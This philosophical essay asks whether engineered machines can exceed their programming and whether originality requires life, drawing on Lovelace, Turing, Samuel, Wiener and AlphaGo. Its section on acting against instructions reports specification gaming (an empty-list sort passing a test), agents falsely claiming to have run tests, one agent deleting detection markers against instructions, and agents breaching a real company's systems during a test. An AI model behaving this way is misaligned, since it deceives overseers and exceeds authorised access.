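# Can artificial beings exceed their programming, and must a thing be alive to do so?

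## The two claims and where they come from

Many people think that a machine can do only what its builders made it to do, and that human beings are different. When a computer does something impressive, people often point out that a programmer is responsible for the result, or that the computer is not even alive. Either remark can seem to settle whether the computer deserves any credit, but the two remarks rest on different claims, and defending one claim does not defend the other.

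The design-limit claim holds that an engineered thing can do nothing beyond what its makers put into it. The life-requirement claim holds that only a living thing can be original or creative in the full sense. An ordinary computer is both engineered and lifeless, so a person who doubts its originality can rely on either claim and rarely has to say which. The design-limit claim is only about what a thing can do, so to deny that the computer is original, its defenders have to add that original work must go beyond what the worker's makers supplied.

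### Lovelace's remark and its later use

The usual source for the design-limit claim is a famous remark by Ada Lovelace about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that the English inventor Charles Babbage designed to perform any calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, Babbage had a large model under construction when he died in 1871, and nobody ever built the engine at full scale. L. F. Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, described the design in French in 1842. Lovelace's English translation, *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, appeared in 1843 with her own notes, and the remark is near the start of the last one, Note G.

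Her notes carefully distinguish the Analytical Engine from Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add. The Difference Engine had seven columns of discs, each of which could add its number to the next, and it produced tables by repeating this operation. The Analytical Engine was to add, subtract, multiply and divide directly, following instructions on punched cards like those that control the pattern in a Jacquard loom. The cards fixed the operations and the numbers were entered separately, so one set of cards would work for endlessly many cases.

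Lovelace begins Note G by warning that people tend to overrate a new thing and then underrate it once they discover their mistake. The Analytical Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any mathematical truth, and its role was to make available what people already knew.

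Lovelace rated the engine more highly than the passage suggests on its own. In Note A she wrote that if the relations between pitched sounds could be expressed in a form the engine could handle, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity. In Note F she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked through. Her example was the motion of the moon, for which astronomers had published about 295 coefficients. They disagreed over many of them, and in fourteen cases over whether the number was positive or negative. She also thought that people could make up laws for series at will and have the engine deduce results they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered this an amusement.

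Lovelace thought the engine would routinely produce things that nobody had seen or expected, so she can hardly have meant that by "originate." She seems to have meant that the engine could not find the relations themselves, which a person had to discover and punch into the cards. Her remark also concerns one particular machine, and it does not rely on the engine being lifeless.

The physicist Douglas Hartree brought Lovelace's remark into the discussion of electronic computers. In November 1946 he had written to *The Times* to object to newspapers calling the new calculating machines electronic brains. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, quotes at length from Hartree's 1949 book, *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. Hartree wrote there that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand, and "all the machine can do is to follow these instructions exactly". He had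 reached this view before finding that Lovelace made the same point a century earlier, and he quoted her two sentences about originating and ordering.

Hartree then added that he was not ruling out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or that would have something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called the question exciting, but said that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have this property. Still, his opposition to the word "brain" was not only technical. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves describes a dispute between Hartree and the mathematician Alan Turing that ran from 1946 to 1951. Hartree valued computers for their speed and saw danger in a fashion for belittling human reason, while Turing expected computers to rival people intellectually.

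Turing (1950) gave the remark its present name. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* discusses nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine, the sixth under the heading "Lady Lovelace's Objection". Turing quoted the same two sentences as Hartree, and most later readers have met the remark in that shortened form, without the mentions of music or the moon.

### Hand-written programs and trained systems

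Lovelace and Hartree both had hand-written programs in mind. A program is a list of instructions that a machine executes, and in a hand-written program a person chooses every instruction. Some instructions may depend on a condition ("if this number is negative, go back to the third step"), but a person has also decided what the machine does in each case.

Lovelace ended Note G with a procedure of this kind for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up when mathematicians expand x/(eˣ − 1) in powers of x. Many people remember it as the first computer program; according to *An Enchantress of Number?*, a reassessment of her mathematical reputation, it belongs to the only paper she ever published. Her formula ties each number to the ones before it:

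0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

The Bs are the Bernoulli numbers, and the As are quantities calculated from n. For n = 1 the formula becomes −1/6 + B₁ = 0, so B₁ is 1/6. For n = 2 it becomes −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃ = 0, so B₃ is −1/30. The engine would feed each answer back into the formula to get the next, without end. Lovelace broke the arithmetic into single operations, starting with a card that doubles n. To write the cards, she had to know how to calculate the hundredth Bernoulli number, but not its value.

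Learning, which Hartree left open, works differently, and engineers now use it to produce most of what people call artificial intelligence. They write a procedure that adjusts a system until it does a task well, instead of writing out how to do the task. In a very small example, the system multiplies its input by a number, w, which starts at 1. The engineers want an input of 2 to produce an output of 6, but the system gives 2. They score the error by squaring the difference, which makes 16. The learning procedure works out in which direction, and how steeply, the score changes as w changes, then moves w in the direction that lowers the score. With a common step size, w goes to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the score to 0.64. After another round w is 2.92, and after more rounds it settles very near 3. Given an input of 5, the system now answers about 15, although the program contains no instruction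 to multiply by 3.

The adjustable number is called a weight, the score is called the objective function, and the process of adjusting the weight is called training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of weights, and for much of its training the score measures how well it predicts the next piece of a text. The designers choose the architecture, which specifies the arithmetic operations, their arrangement and the number of weights. They also choose the training data and the objective function, and they write the learning procedure.

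The designers do not choose the weights or each thing the system will do, although they can test it and train it further if they dislike what they find. Anyone could have worked out the answer of 3 in the small example in advance, but nobody can do that with billions of weights, so the designers learn what their system does largely by running it.

A trained system still has a program, and the machine follows it exactly, but that program contains the learning procedure, not the behaviour the system learns. Lovelace's phrase "we know how to order" fits the Bernoulli cards perfectly but fits a language model rather awkwardly, because the model's designers know how to order the training but often not the result. A defender of the design-limit claim can reply that whoever chose the data, the score and the procedure still put the result in, though indirectly. Much of the argument over the claim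 is about whether that reply works.

### Why neither claim follows from the other

This doesn't affect the claim that only living things can be original. A trained system is no more alive than a hand-written one, so if that claim is true, it doesn't matter how the system got its weights. Two cases that don't involve computers show more clearly that the two claims are separate.

If biologists write a bacterium's genome on a computer, build the DNA from chemicals and put it into a cell that feeds, repairs itself and divides, the resulting cell is engineered. According to the design-limit claim, it can therefore do nothing beyond what the biologists put into it. But the cell is also alive, so the life-requirement claim doesn't rule out its being original. Nor does that claim guarantee originality, since it only makes life necessary for it, and many living things are presumably not original at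 all. With present techniques, such a cell is only partly engineered, because biologists borrow most of its machinery from nature. But a cell they assembled entirely from lifeless parts would also be alive, and every part of it would be their work.

Suppose a river breaks its bank in a flood and cuts a new channel across a plain. Nobody designed the river, so the design-limit claim does not apply to it. The life-requirement claim does apply, and it implies that the river has no originality, however new the channel. Each claim excludes something that the other allows, so neither follows from the other. The claims lead to the same conclusion about computers only because computers happen to be both made and lifeless.

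So evidence against one claim may not count against the other. If a computer proved a theorem by a method that none of its makers had thought of, defenders of the design-limit claim would at least have to explain how their claim allows for this. A defender of the life-requirement claim could accept that the computer found the proof this way and still deny that it had been original.

One can accept both claims, either one alone, or neither, and people have held or come close to holding each of these four positions. If dictionaries are a guide, accepting both was more or less common sense in 1950. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes a definition of "machine" from that time which contrasts it with "a being having life, consciousness and will". The entry also applies the word to a person who acts without intelligence, merely from habit or in obedience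 to a rule, so it links lifelessness with rule-following. A participant in a 1949 Manchester seminar on minds and machines, which Turing attended, later quoted the entry against him.

Hartree comes close to accepting the design-limit claim without the life-requirement claim. He applied the design-limit claim to the machines of his day because people had written their instructions, but he was open to equipment that would think for itself without being alive, so he did not hold the claim about every possible machine. A clearer example would be a religious believer who thinks that no artefact can exceed its design and that God, whom nobody made and who has no metabolism, is the most original being there is. Such a believer has to reject the life-requirement claim, at least in the biologist's sense of "living".

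Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, is the nearest figure in the same debate to someone making the life-requirement claim alone. He tied intelligence to the animal nervous system and its hormones, and would not agree that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Because this condition concerns what causes the sonnet, Jefferson would have refused one produced by chance, even though it would contain much that no designer had put there. He is still an imperfect example. He asked for more than life, since a moss is alive but has no nervous system, and Gonçalves notes that Jefferson also cited with approval Descartes's point that a parrot repeats only what people have taught it, which sounds much closer to Lovelace.

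Turing rejected both claims. In a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley from about June 1951, which Gonçalves prints, he predicted that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. He added that nobody would ever make a man by such means, and that the result would be "another species of the thinking genus".

Someone can reject both claims and still deny that existing machines are original. In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, Delacroix (2021) thinks that Lovelace was right about today's learning machines too, but Delacroix's reasons do not depend on whether the machines are alive or had designers. In her account, originating something requires the ability to question and change the conventions one starts from, and an audience that carries the result into some further practice. She argues that present machines lack the powers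 of interpretation this requires. Her verdict on them matches that of someone who holds the life-requirement claim, but she could in principle revise it for a machine that acquired those powers, whereas the other person would first want to know whether the machine was alive.

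## Six things "exceeding its programming" can mean

"Exceeding its programming" can mean at least six things. A machine might play chess better than its builders, for example, or rewrite its own code, and it may do the first without being able to do the second. People who argue over the design-limit claim often have different meanings in mind. The meanings need separating because examples have already settled the question for some of them, while it is still open for others.

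### Doing better than the makers

A system outperforms its makers if it scores higher than any of them at a stated task, on a stated measure. Most machines that do this raise no philosophical question. Nobody thinks a crane has escaped its design because it can lift more than the engineers who built it. The matter seems different when the task calls for judgement, and the favourite example around 1950 was chess. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) conceded that a machine might sometimes defeat the designer of its program, but added that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken its play.

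W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on the theory of self-regulating machines, put the question in the title of a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He was asking whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. A famous argument for the existence of God assumes that nothing can. According to an editor's introduction to Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), his answer was that a machine can if its designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The extra design comes from the environment, so the machine's true designer is the person and the environment together.

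Ashby's 1956 paper responds to a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. Ashby compares this critic to a medieval engineer who knows that no lever or pulley gives out more work than a man puts in, and who concludes that no machine can amplify a man's power. Yet one stoker can keep a factory running by shovelling coal. He uses a little energy to lift the coal, and the coal releases far more when it burns, so his power is amplified while energy is conserved.

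Selection can also work in two stages, with a small selection leading to a larger one. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. He picks Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The example shows that a person can start a search without being able to carry it out. It doesn't show selection coming from nowhere, because the secretary relies on a directory that somebody has printed.

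Checkers soon provided a real case. Arthur Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel, who worked on an IBM 704, was that person. The program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

score = piece advantage + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆

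Each t measures a feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each c sets how much that feature counts and whether it counts for or against the player. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he did not know the right values of the cs. The program found them by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it got by looking ahead from a later position in the same game. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the player's favour should have had more weight. The program also replaced features that repeatedly proved uninformative with unused ones from the list. It could not invent features, and Samuel had never managed to define for it some of the ideas that expert players used.

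The test results he describes are more modest than the headline claim. In a first series of 28 games between two of its versions, the program went from playing extremely poorly to being what observers called "a better-than-average player". It still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used these checkers programs to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Machines, he wrote, "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The programs chose from a rigid list of factors, yet they beat their programmer. People who had played them saw originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. Wiener concluded that such machines were no longer fully under their makers' control.

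Samuel, whose own program could outplay him, defended the popular belief in a reply in *Science* that September. In the extracts printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argues, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. To think otherwise, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His later comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) were no softer, describing Wiener's late worries as an "almost paranoid obsession".

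The two men disagreed less than they seem to have thought. Samuel had already announced that a program could outplay its author, and in 1960 he denied that it had purposes of its own. Wiener's warning did not depend on a program having purposes. He feared machines that work too fast for people to follow and that reach a badly chosen goal by unexpected means. They do conflict over the words "put in", since Samuel had to count the weights as something he put in, although he had not known what they were.

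### Doing what the makers did not foresee

Behaviour is unforeseen if none of the makers predicted it. This condition is weak, because they may not have tried. A stronger condition is that nobody could have predicted the behaviour without running the system or doing an equivalent amount of calculation.

Makers can also foresee what kind of result a machine will reach without foreseeing the exact one. Ashby built the Homeostat from four electrical boxes, each with a needle, that disturbed one another. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine switched to other internal settings, which he had taken from a table of random numbers. He had built it to stop only at a combination of settings that kept the needles steady, but he did not know which of about 300,000 combinations that would be.

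The best-known recent example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game, a stone placed on the fifth line from the edge, looked like a mistake to several commentators. AlphaGo had learned to predict moves from a large collection of human games, then improved by playing against itself. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reports that the program estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search and its estimates of who was winning favoured the move.

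DeepMind's engineers wanted AlphaGo to play strong moves, and move 37 was one, so it was unforeseen in the same way as the Homeostat's resting place. It probably meets the stronger condition too, because none of the engineers played Go nearly well enough to work out the move themselves, and the obvious way to predict AlphaGo's choice was to run AlphaGo.

Sometimes makers are surprised because they were wrong about what is possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects dozens of researchers' anecdotes about programs that copy candidate designs with random changes and keep those that score well. One team wanted to find many different ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground.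 The program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Such behaviour can still be explained. The elbow gait is easy to understand once one sees it. Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but pointed out that this might be long after the machine had finished.

### Having abilities nobody specified

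An ability is unspecified if a system can reliably do a task that its makers neither wrote instructions for nor scored during training. A surprising move may be just one use of an ability that the makers did specify, as when AlphaGo, which was built to play Go, made a move that experts didn't expect. An ability can be unspecified even if the makers hoped for it or expected it.

In 1959, Samuel contrasted two approaches to machine learning. A randomly connected network trained by reward and punishment might one day become a general-purpose learner, but the networks of the time were far too small. He chose the other approach, a highly organised program that could learn only certain things. It worked on the computers he had, but each new application needed a new program.

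The larger networks he was waiting for provide the example. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training objective was only to predict the next character of a review. The researchers found a single unit in the trained network whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. A simple classifier using the network's internal values sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative more accurately than earlier systems built for that purpose. When the researchers set the unit's value by hand, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews accordingly.

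No one had told the network to detect approval. The objective rewarded it indirectly, since a reviewer who hated a blender is more likely to go on to write "broke" than "perfect". This explains how the network could acquire the ability without anyone specifying it. The researchers also had to give their classifier some labelled examples, so they helped a little to turn what the network had learned into a usable skill.

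### Producing what was not in the training examples

Producing something new relative to training is easy in the literal sense, which requires only that the output not occur among the training examples. Any source of random symbols can do it. Ashby illustrated this with the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. He estimated that, on a suitable code, the left and right turns of colliding molecules spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second in every cubic centimetre of air. A child might doodle it too, but would just as readily doodle that the sum is 2, and learning mathematics consists largely of ceasing to write the false versions. In his view, new ideas are easy to produce but hard to choose among.

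The interesting version also requires the new output to be correct, which makes it generalisation. Samuel built two learning programs that show the difference this makes. His rote learner stored board positions with the scores it had worked out for them, eventually about 53,000. These helped only when one of them turned up again, on the board or in the program's look-ahead. It played the opening well, because the same positions recur there, and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. The other program stored no positions. It learned by adjusting the weights in a formula that could score any position, including ones that had never arisen in its games. It soon played a good middle game, though its openings stayed weak.

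The formula scored new positions automatically, just as the one-weight system in the previous section turned 5 into 15 after training on an input of 2 and an output of 6. It is not very impressive that 15 was missing from the examples. How far a trained system can move from its examples and still be right has to be measured, and it varies with the system and the task.

### Acting against the makers' instructions or intent

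A system acts against its makers if it does something they told it not to do, or something they would reject given what they were trying to achieve. It can do either without departing from its program. Makers express their intention in an objective function or in instructions, which may leave something out. The system can then satisfy the objective as written while defeating its purpose.

Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner wants to make money, and at first making more bottles achieves that. But the machinery keeps producing after people stop buying, and the unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he finds out. The machinery has done what its program required. Wiener advised people to check, before starting a machine they cannot easily stop, that its goal is what they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

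A footnote in the checkers paper gives a more exact example. Samuel's program adjusted its weights so that the score of a position would agree with the score found further along in the game. But if the program scored positions only by a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, the two scores would always match and the program would have learned nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the score to include the piece advantage.

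He foresaw the problem, and other researchers have since found it in their results. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that Karl Sims, a computer artist, evolved to move fast. Some grew into tall, rigid towers and picked up speed by falling over. Lehman and colleagues also describe a software repair program that had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The test checked that the numbers in the output were in order, so the repaired routine passed by returning an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order.

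In these cases the machine followed its objective too literally, so a defender of the design-limit claim can reasonably say that it did what its makers specified. That defense is harder to make when a machine violates an explicit prohibition. A prohibition given to a language model in plain English is part of the model's input, not an instruction that the processor executes, so the machine can run its program perfectly while the model does what it was told not to do. Such failures also happen outside laboratories. In July 2026, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

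Under this definition, a system does what its makers forbade whenever its behavior differs from what they wanted. It need not rebel or wish for anything. It could be worse than its makers at everything and perfectly predictable, like a vending machine that always keeps the change.

### Altering its own program or goals

A system alters its own program if it changes the instructions it runs on, and it alters its goals if it changes the aim of those instructions. Ordinary training counts as neither, because it changes only the weights.

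*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites part of its own program. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and ordinary code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and shows it a record of tasks it failed. The agent proposes an improvement and edits its own code to implement it. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, because one of them may lead to a later improvement.

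After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to generate several solutions and choose among them. Scores rose less when the researchers stopped the agents from improving the part that proposes changes, so the self-modification seems to have contributed to the gains.

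The designers chose the language model, and no agent could change its weights. They also fixed the rules for choosing agents from the archive and the tests that defined what counted as an improvement. The system therefore rewrote its methods but could not replace its goal.

In a separate experiment, agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run, and the researchers asked the system to reduce this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims, although they had told it not to. It was still optimizing for the score rather than choosing a new aim, so this case belongs with the empty list, even though the agent used a method the researchers had ruled out.

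Samuel's checkers program treated having more pieces than the opponent as good. If he reversed the sign of that one term, he wrote, the program would play give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and further learning could only make it better at losing them. Learning would not restore the original goal. To replace a goal on purpose, a system would need some standard for preferring the new one, and if the designers supplied that standard, they would seem to have fixed a higher-level goal. Whether a goal could instead arise from the system's own needs is a separate question, which bears on the claim that a thing must be alive to exceed its programming.

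### What nothing can exceed

"Exceeding its programming" could mean doing something that one's physical makeup does not allow. No machine does this, because even when an agent rewrites its own code, the processor does only what its circuits, stored instructions and inputs permit. People don't do it either, since their brains and muscles do only what physics and their own structure allow. This meaning therefore would not distinguish people from machines.

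Obeying physical law is also different from following a program, though the two are easy to confuse. Samuel made an exception for malfunctions, and a computer with a failing memory chip does depart from its instructions. It still obeys the laws of physics, and no one would call its garbage output original. A defender of the design-limit claim must therefore use "exceeding" to mean something that requires more than departing from the program but less than breaking physical law.

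The examples settle the questions in the table's middle column. The last column lists what people can still reasonably dispute after accepting all the examples.

| Sense | Settled by examples | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Doing better than the makers | Yes: the checkers program, AlphaGo | Whether the makers still "put in" a skill they lack |
| Doing what they did not foresee | Yes: move 37, the elbow-walking robot | Whether surprising the makers is any evidence of originality |
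| Having abilities nobody specified | Yes: the network that tracked approval in reviews | Whether the data and the objective already contained the ability |
| Producing what was not in the training examples | Yes, and easily | How far from the examples a system can go and still be right |
| Acting against instructions or intent | Yes: the empty list, the removed markers | Whether this is ever more than a mismatch with what the makers wanted |
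| Altering its own program or goals | For the program, in part: the Darwin Gödel Machine | Whether a system can replace the goal its makers fixed, and whether the new goal would be its own |

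## The argument that nothing comes out that the makers did not put in

Several of the disputes these examples leave open are about what counts as putting something into a machine. Samuel's remark that nothing comes out of a machine unless people have put it in rests on an argument that depends mostly on one step.

Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci, who together built a program that writes stories, have paraphrased Lovelace's objection. Creation requires at least originating something, but computers originate nothing, because "they merely do that which we order them, via programs, to do." It takes some further steps to get from doing what we order to originating nothing. Written out in full, the argument might run:

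1. To create something, a thing must at least originate it.
2. Everything a computer does follows from its program and its inputs.
3. The makers put in the program and the inputs.
4. If a result follows from what the makers put in, then the makers put in the result too.
5. If the makers put in the result, the computer did not originate it.
6. So a computer originates nothing, and therefore creates nothing.

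The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Premise 1 is hardly worth rejecting, since it is a minimal claim that even people who think creation takes much more than origination can accept.

### Descartes's principle about causes

Premise 4 resembles a much older idea, that an effect cannot contain more than its cause. A famous version appears in Descartes's Third Meditation (1641). He thought it evident that the total cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself, since any extra reality would have to come from nothing.

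Descartes needed the principle to prove that God exists. He found in his mind the idea of an infinite being, and he held that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as whatever the idea represents. He concluded that he could not have made up this idea himself, because he was finite, so an infinite being must have given it to him. He compared ideas to images, which can fall short of the things they come from but cannot contain anything greater. If we replace the idea with a machine's output, and its source with the machine's maker, we get something very like premise 4.

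But the replacement doesn't quite work, because by "reality" Descartes meant a rank on a scale. An infinite substance ranks highest, then finite substances such as stones and people, then their properties, such as shape. A computer and its maker are both finite, so the principle gives no reason why the maker could cause a new theorem and the computer could not. Descartes even thought he could have put together his ideas of animals and angels if neither existed. The design-limit claim requires replacing "reality" with something like skill or information. The principle is false for skill, as Samuel's checkers program showed, but it is true for information in one exact but rather narrow sense.

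Descartes's own example of heat raises another problem. He wrote that only something at least as perfect as heat can heat a body that was not already warm. Yet two cold sticks become hot if someone rubs them together. Descartes allowed a cause to contain its effect either as such or "eminently", in some higher form, so he could answer that the motion contains the heat eminently. But if a cause can contain its effect in a different form, one can always claim afterwards that it did, and the principle no longer rules anything out. The phrase "put in" has the same problem. If Samuel can claim that he put in a winning strategy by putting in a learning procedure, no strategy his program found could count against him.

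### Who supplies what a computer works on

Premise 2 is true of any computer that is working properly, because it covers the inputs as well as the program. Premise 3 then has to be that the makers supplied the inputs, and usually they didn't. A chess program gets half the moves of every game from its opponent. Language models learn from text written by millions of people who had nothing to do with building them. Other systems learn from measurements of stars or proteins, which nobody composed.

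One could repair premise 3 by counting everyone whose work went into the machine as one of its makers. It would then follow that a machine adds nothing to what people as a whole have given it, but it could still go far beyond the engineers who built it. The repair also doesn't cover the stars and the proteins.

In some cases, though, premise 3 is close to true. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. Its engineers supplied the rules and a learning procedure, both simple to describe. The trained program played better than any person and had megabytes of information in its weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a puzzle about where information comes from. If AlphaZero originated anything, the fault in the argument must lie in premise 4 or 5.

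### Turing's replies

Turing answered Lovelace in two parts of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and some of his answers are much better than others. He agreed with Hartree that she had no evidence that the machines of her time could think for themselves, but pointed out that they might have had the ability anyway. The Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have done so too, given the right punched cards. This shows that the answer depends on the program rather than on whether the machine is made of brass or valves, but it doesn't show that any machine can originate something.

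Turing then took up the complaint that a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked who could be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles. This challenges premise 5, because we usually accept that a pupil can originate something even if a teacher prepared the way. It would not persuade someone willing to say that most people originate nothing either.

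Turing preferred to put the complaint as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer that directly. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency". For example, he would assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, and by the time he ran the experiment he had forgotten the assumption. He expected a critic to object that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes as much of a creative act.

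Turing also thought that people deny machines can surprise us because of a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. The fallacy is to assume that as soon as a mind knows a fact, it knows all the consequences of that fact. This assumption is often useful, but it is false, and it leads people to think there is no value in merely working out consequences.

A puzzle from later in the paper, which he used for another purpose, illustrates this. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone who understands the question knows enough to settle it, and could write a program that tries 51, then 52, and so on. Yet most readers will not know the answer without some work. The program finds it on the 31st attempt, since the digits of 81 add up to 9 and 9 squared is 81. The question already determined this result, but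 the person who asked it need not have known the answer.

The remaining reply is about teaching. Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day for fifty years, might produce a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He preferred to write a simple program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. One method was to build the machine so that a reward made it more likely to repeat what it had just done and a punishment made it less likely. He taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

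Turing knew that a learning machine can seem paradoxical, because if its rules completely describe how it will react to anything that happens to it, it is unclear how learning can change them. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and only lesser, temporary ones change, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. In a modern system, the learning procedure corresponds to the constitution and the weights to the laws passed under it.

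Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, and he added in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines mattered to Turing mainly as an answer to Lovelace, and that this makes better sense of his reply about surprise.

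Turing also suggested that an idea put into a machine might produce a brief response and then die away, like the sound of a piano string. A neutron entering a small atomic pile has a similar effect, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds are like the smaller pile, in that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, but did not claim to have shown that it could, and described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

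### Surprising, unpredictable and underivable

Turing went further in a 1951 BBC broadcast, saying that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something. Delacroix objects that Turing had replaced the idea of originating something with the idea of surprising somebody. Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something.

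Surprise isn't sufficient, because a rainbow can surprise people and a mother may never know what her toddler will do next. It isn't necessary either, because someone may be unsurprised when a gifted friend produces an original theorem. Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, in which a prediction simply fails, from surprises that make people rethink their understanding of something. An earlier paper, *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?* (Delacroix, 2017), explained that Turing's mistaken voltages are trivial surprises because people expect their calculations to go wrong from time to time.

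AlphaGo's move 37 made experts rethink the game. Delacroix argues that it was the experts who originated something, because they recognised that the move challenged assumptions they all shared, when they might have dismissed it as another odd move. She compares AlphaGo with a system that searches for stable arrangements of atoms in crystals. She argues that both only make available what experts are already acquainted with, since the experts know the rules of Go and the equations of quantum mechanics.

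Her objection to surprise seems right, and it rules out the 1951 suggestion, at least as a definition of originating. But the comparison with crystals repeats the mistake that Turing warned about. Knowing the rules of Go is not the same as knowing the good moves, which players have to learn through practice. Delacroix may still be right that AlphaGo originated nothing, because she thinks originating something requires an effort to interpret and challenge shared expectations. That reason concerns how the move came about, and it would apply even if premise 4 were false.

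Surprise proves less than Turing hoped for another reason. Many results that nobody could predict without running the program are still derivable, meaning that they follow from the program and its inputs. Turing gave an example himself, in answer to a different objection. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took in one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study the replies and predict the answer to a number they had not tried. Yet the program fixed every reply, and anyone with a copy could have worked them out by hand, given enough time.

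So a defender of the design-limit claim can accept any amount of surprise or unpredictability. What the makers supplied still determined the outcome, and on one understanding the claim means only that.

### What the program determines and what the makers knew

On that understanding, putting in a result means supplying what determines it. Premise 4 is then trivially true, because what the makers supplied determines whatever follows from it. But premise 5 becomes the claim that a computer cannot originate a result if the makers' contribution determines it, and it isn't obvious why one should believe this. One would have to hold that a result is originated only if nothing earlier determines it, and it is at least doubtful that anything people produce meets that condition.

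"Put in" might instead mean that the makers knew the result. Premise 5 is then quite plausible, since a typist does not originate a poem that I dictate. But premise 4 becomes the claim that the makers know everything that follows from what they supply, and the search for 81 refutes that. The argument is convincing only if "put in" means different things in premises 4 and 5.

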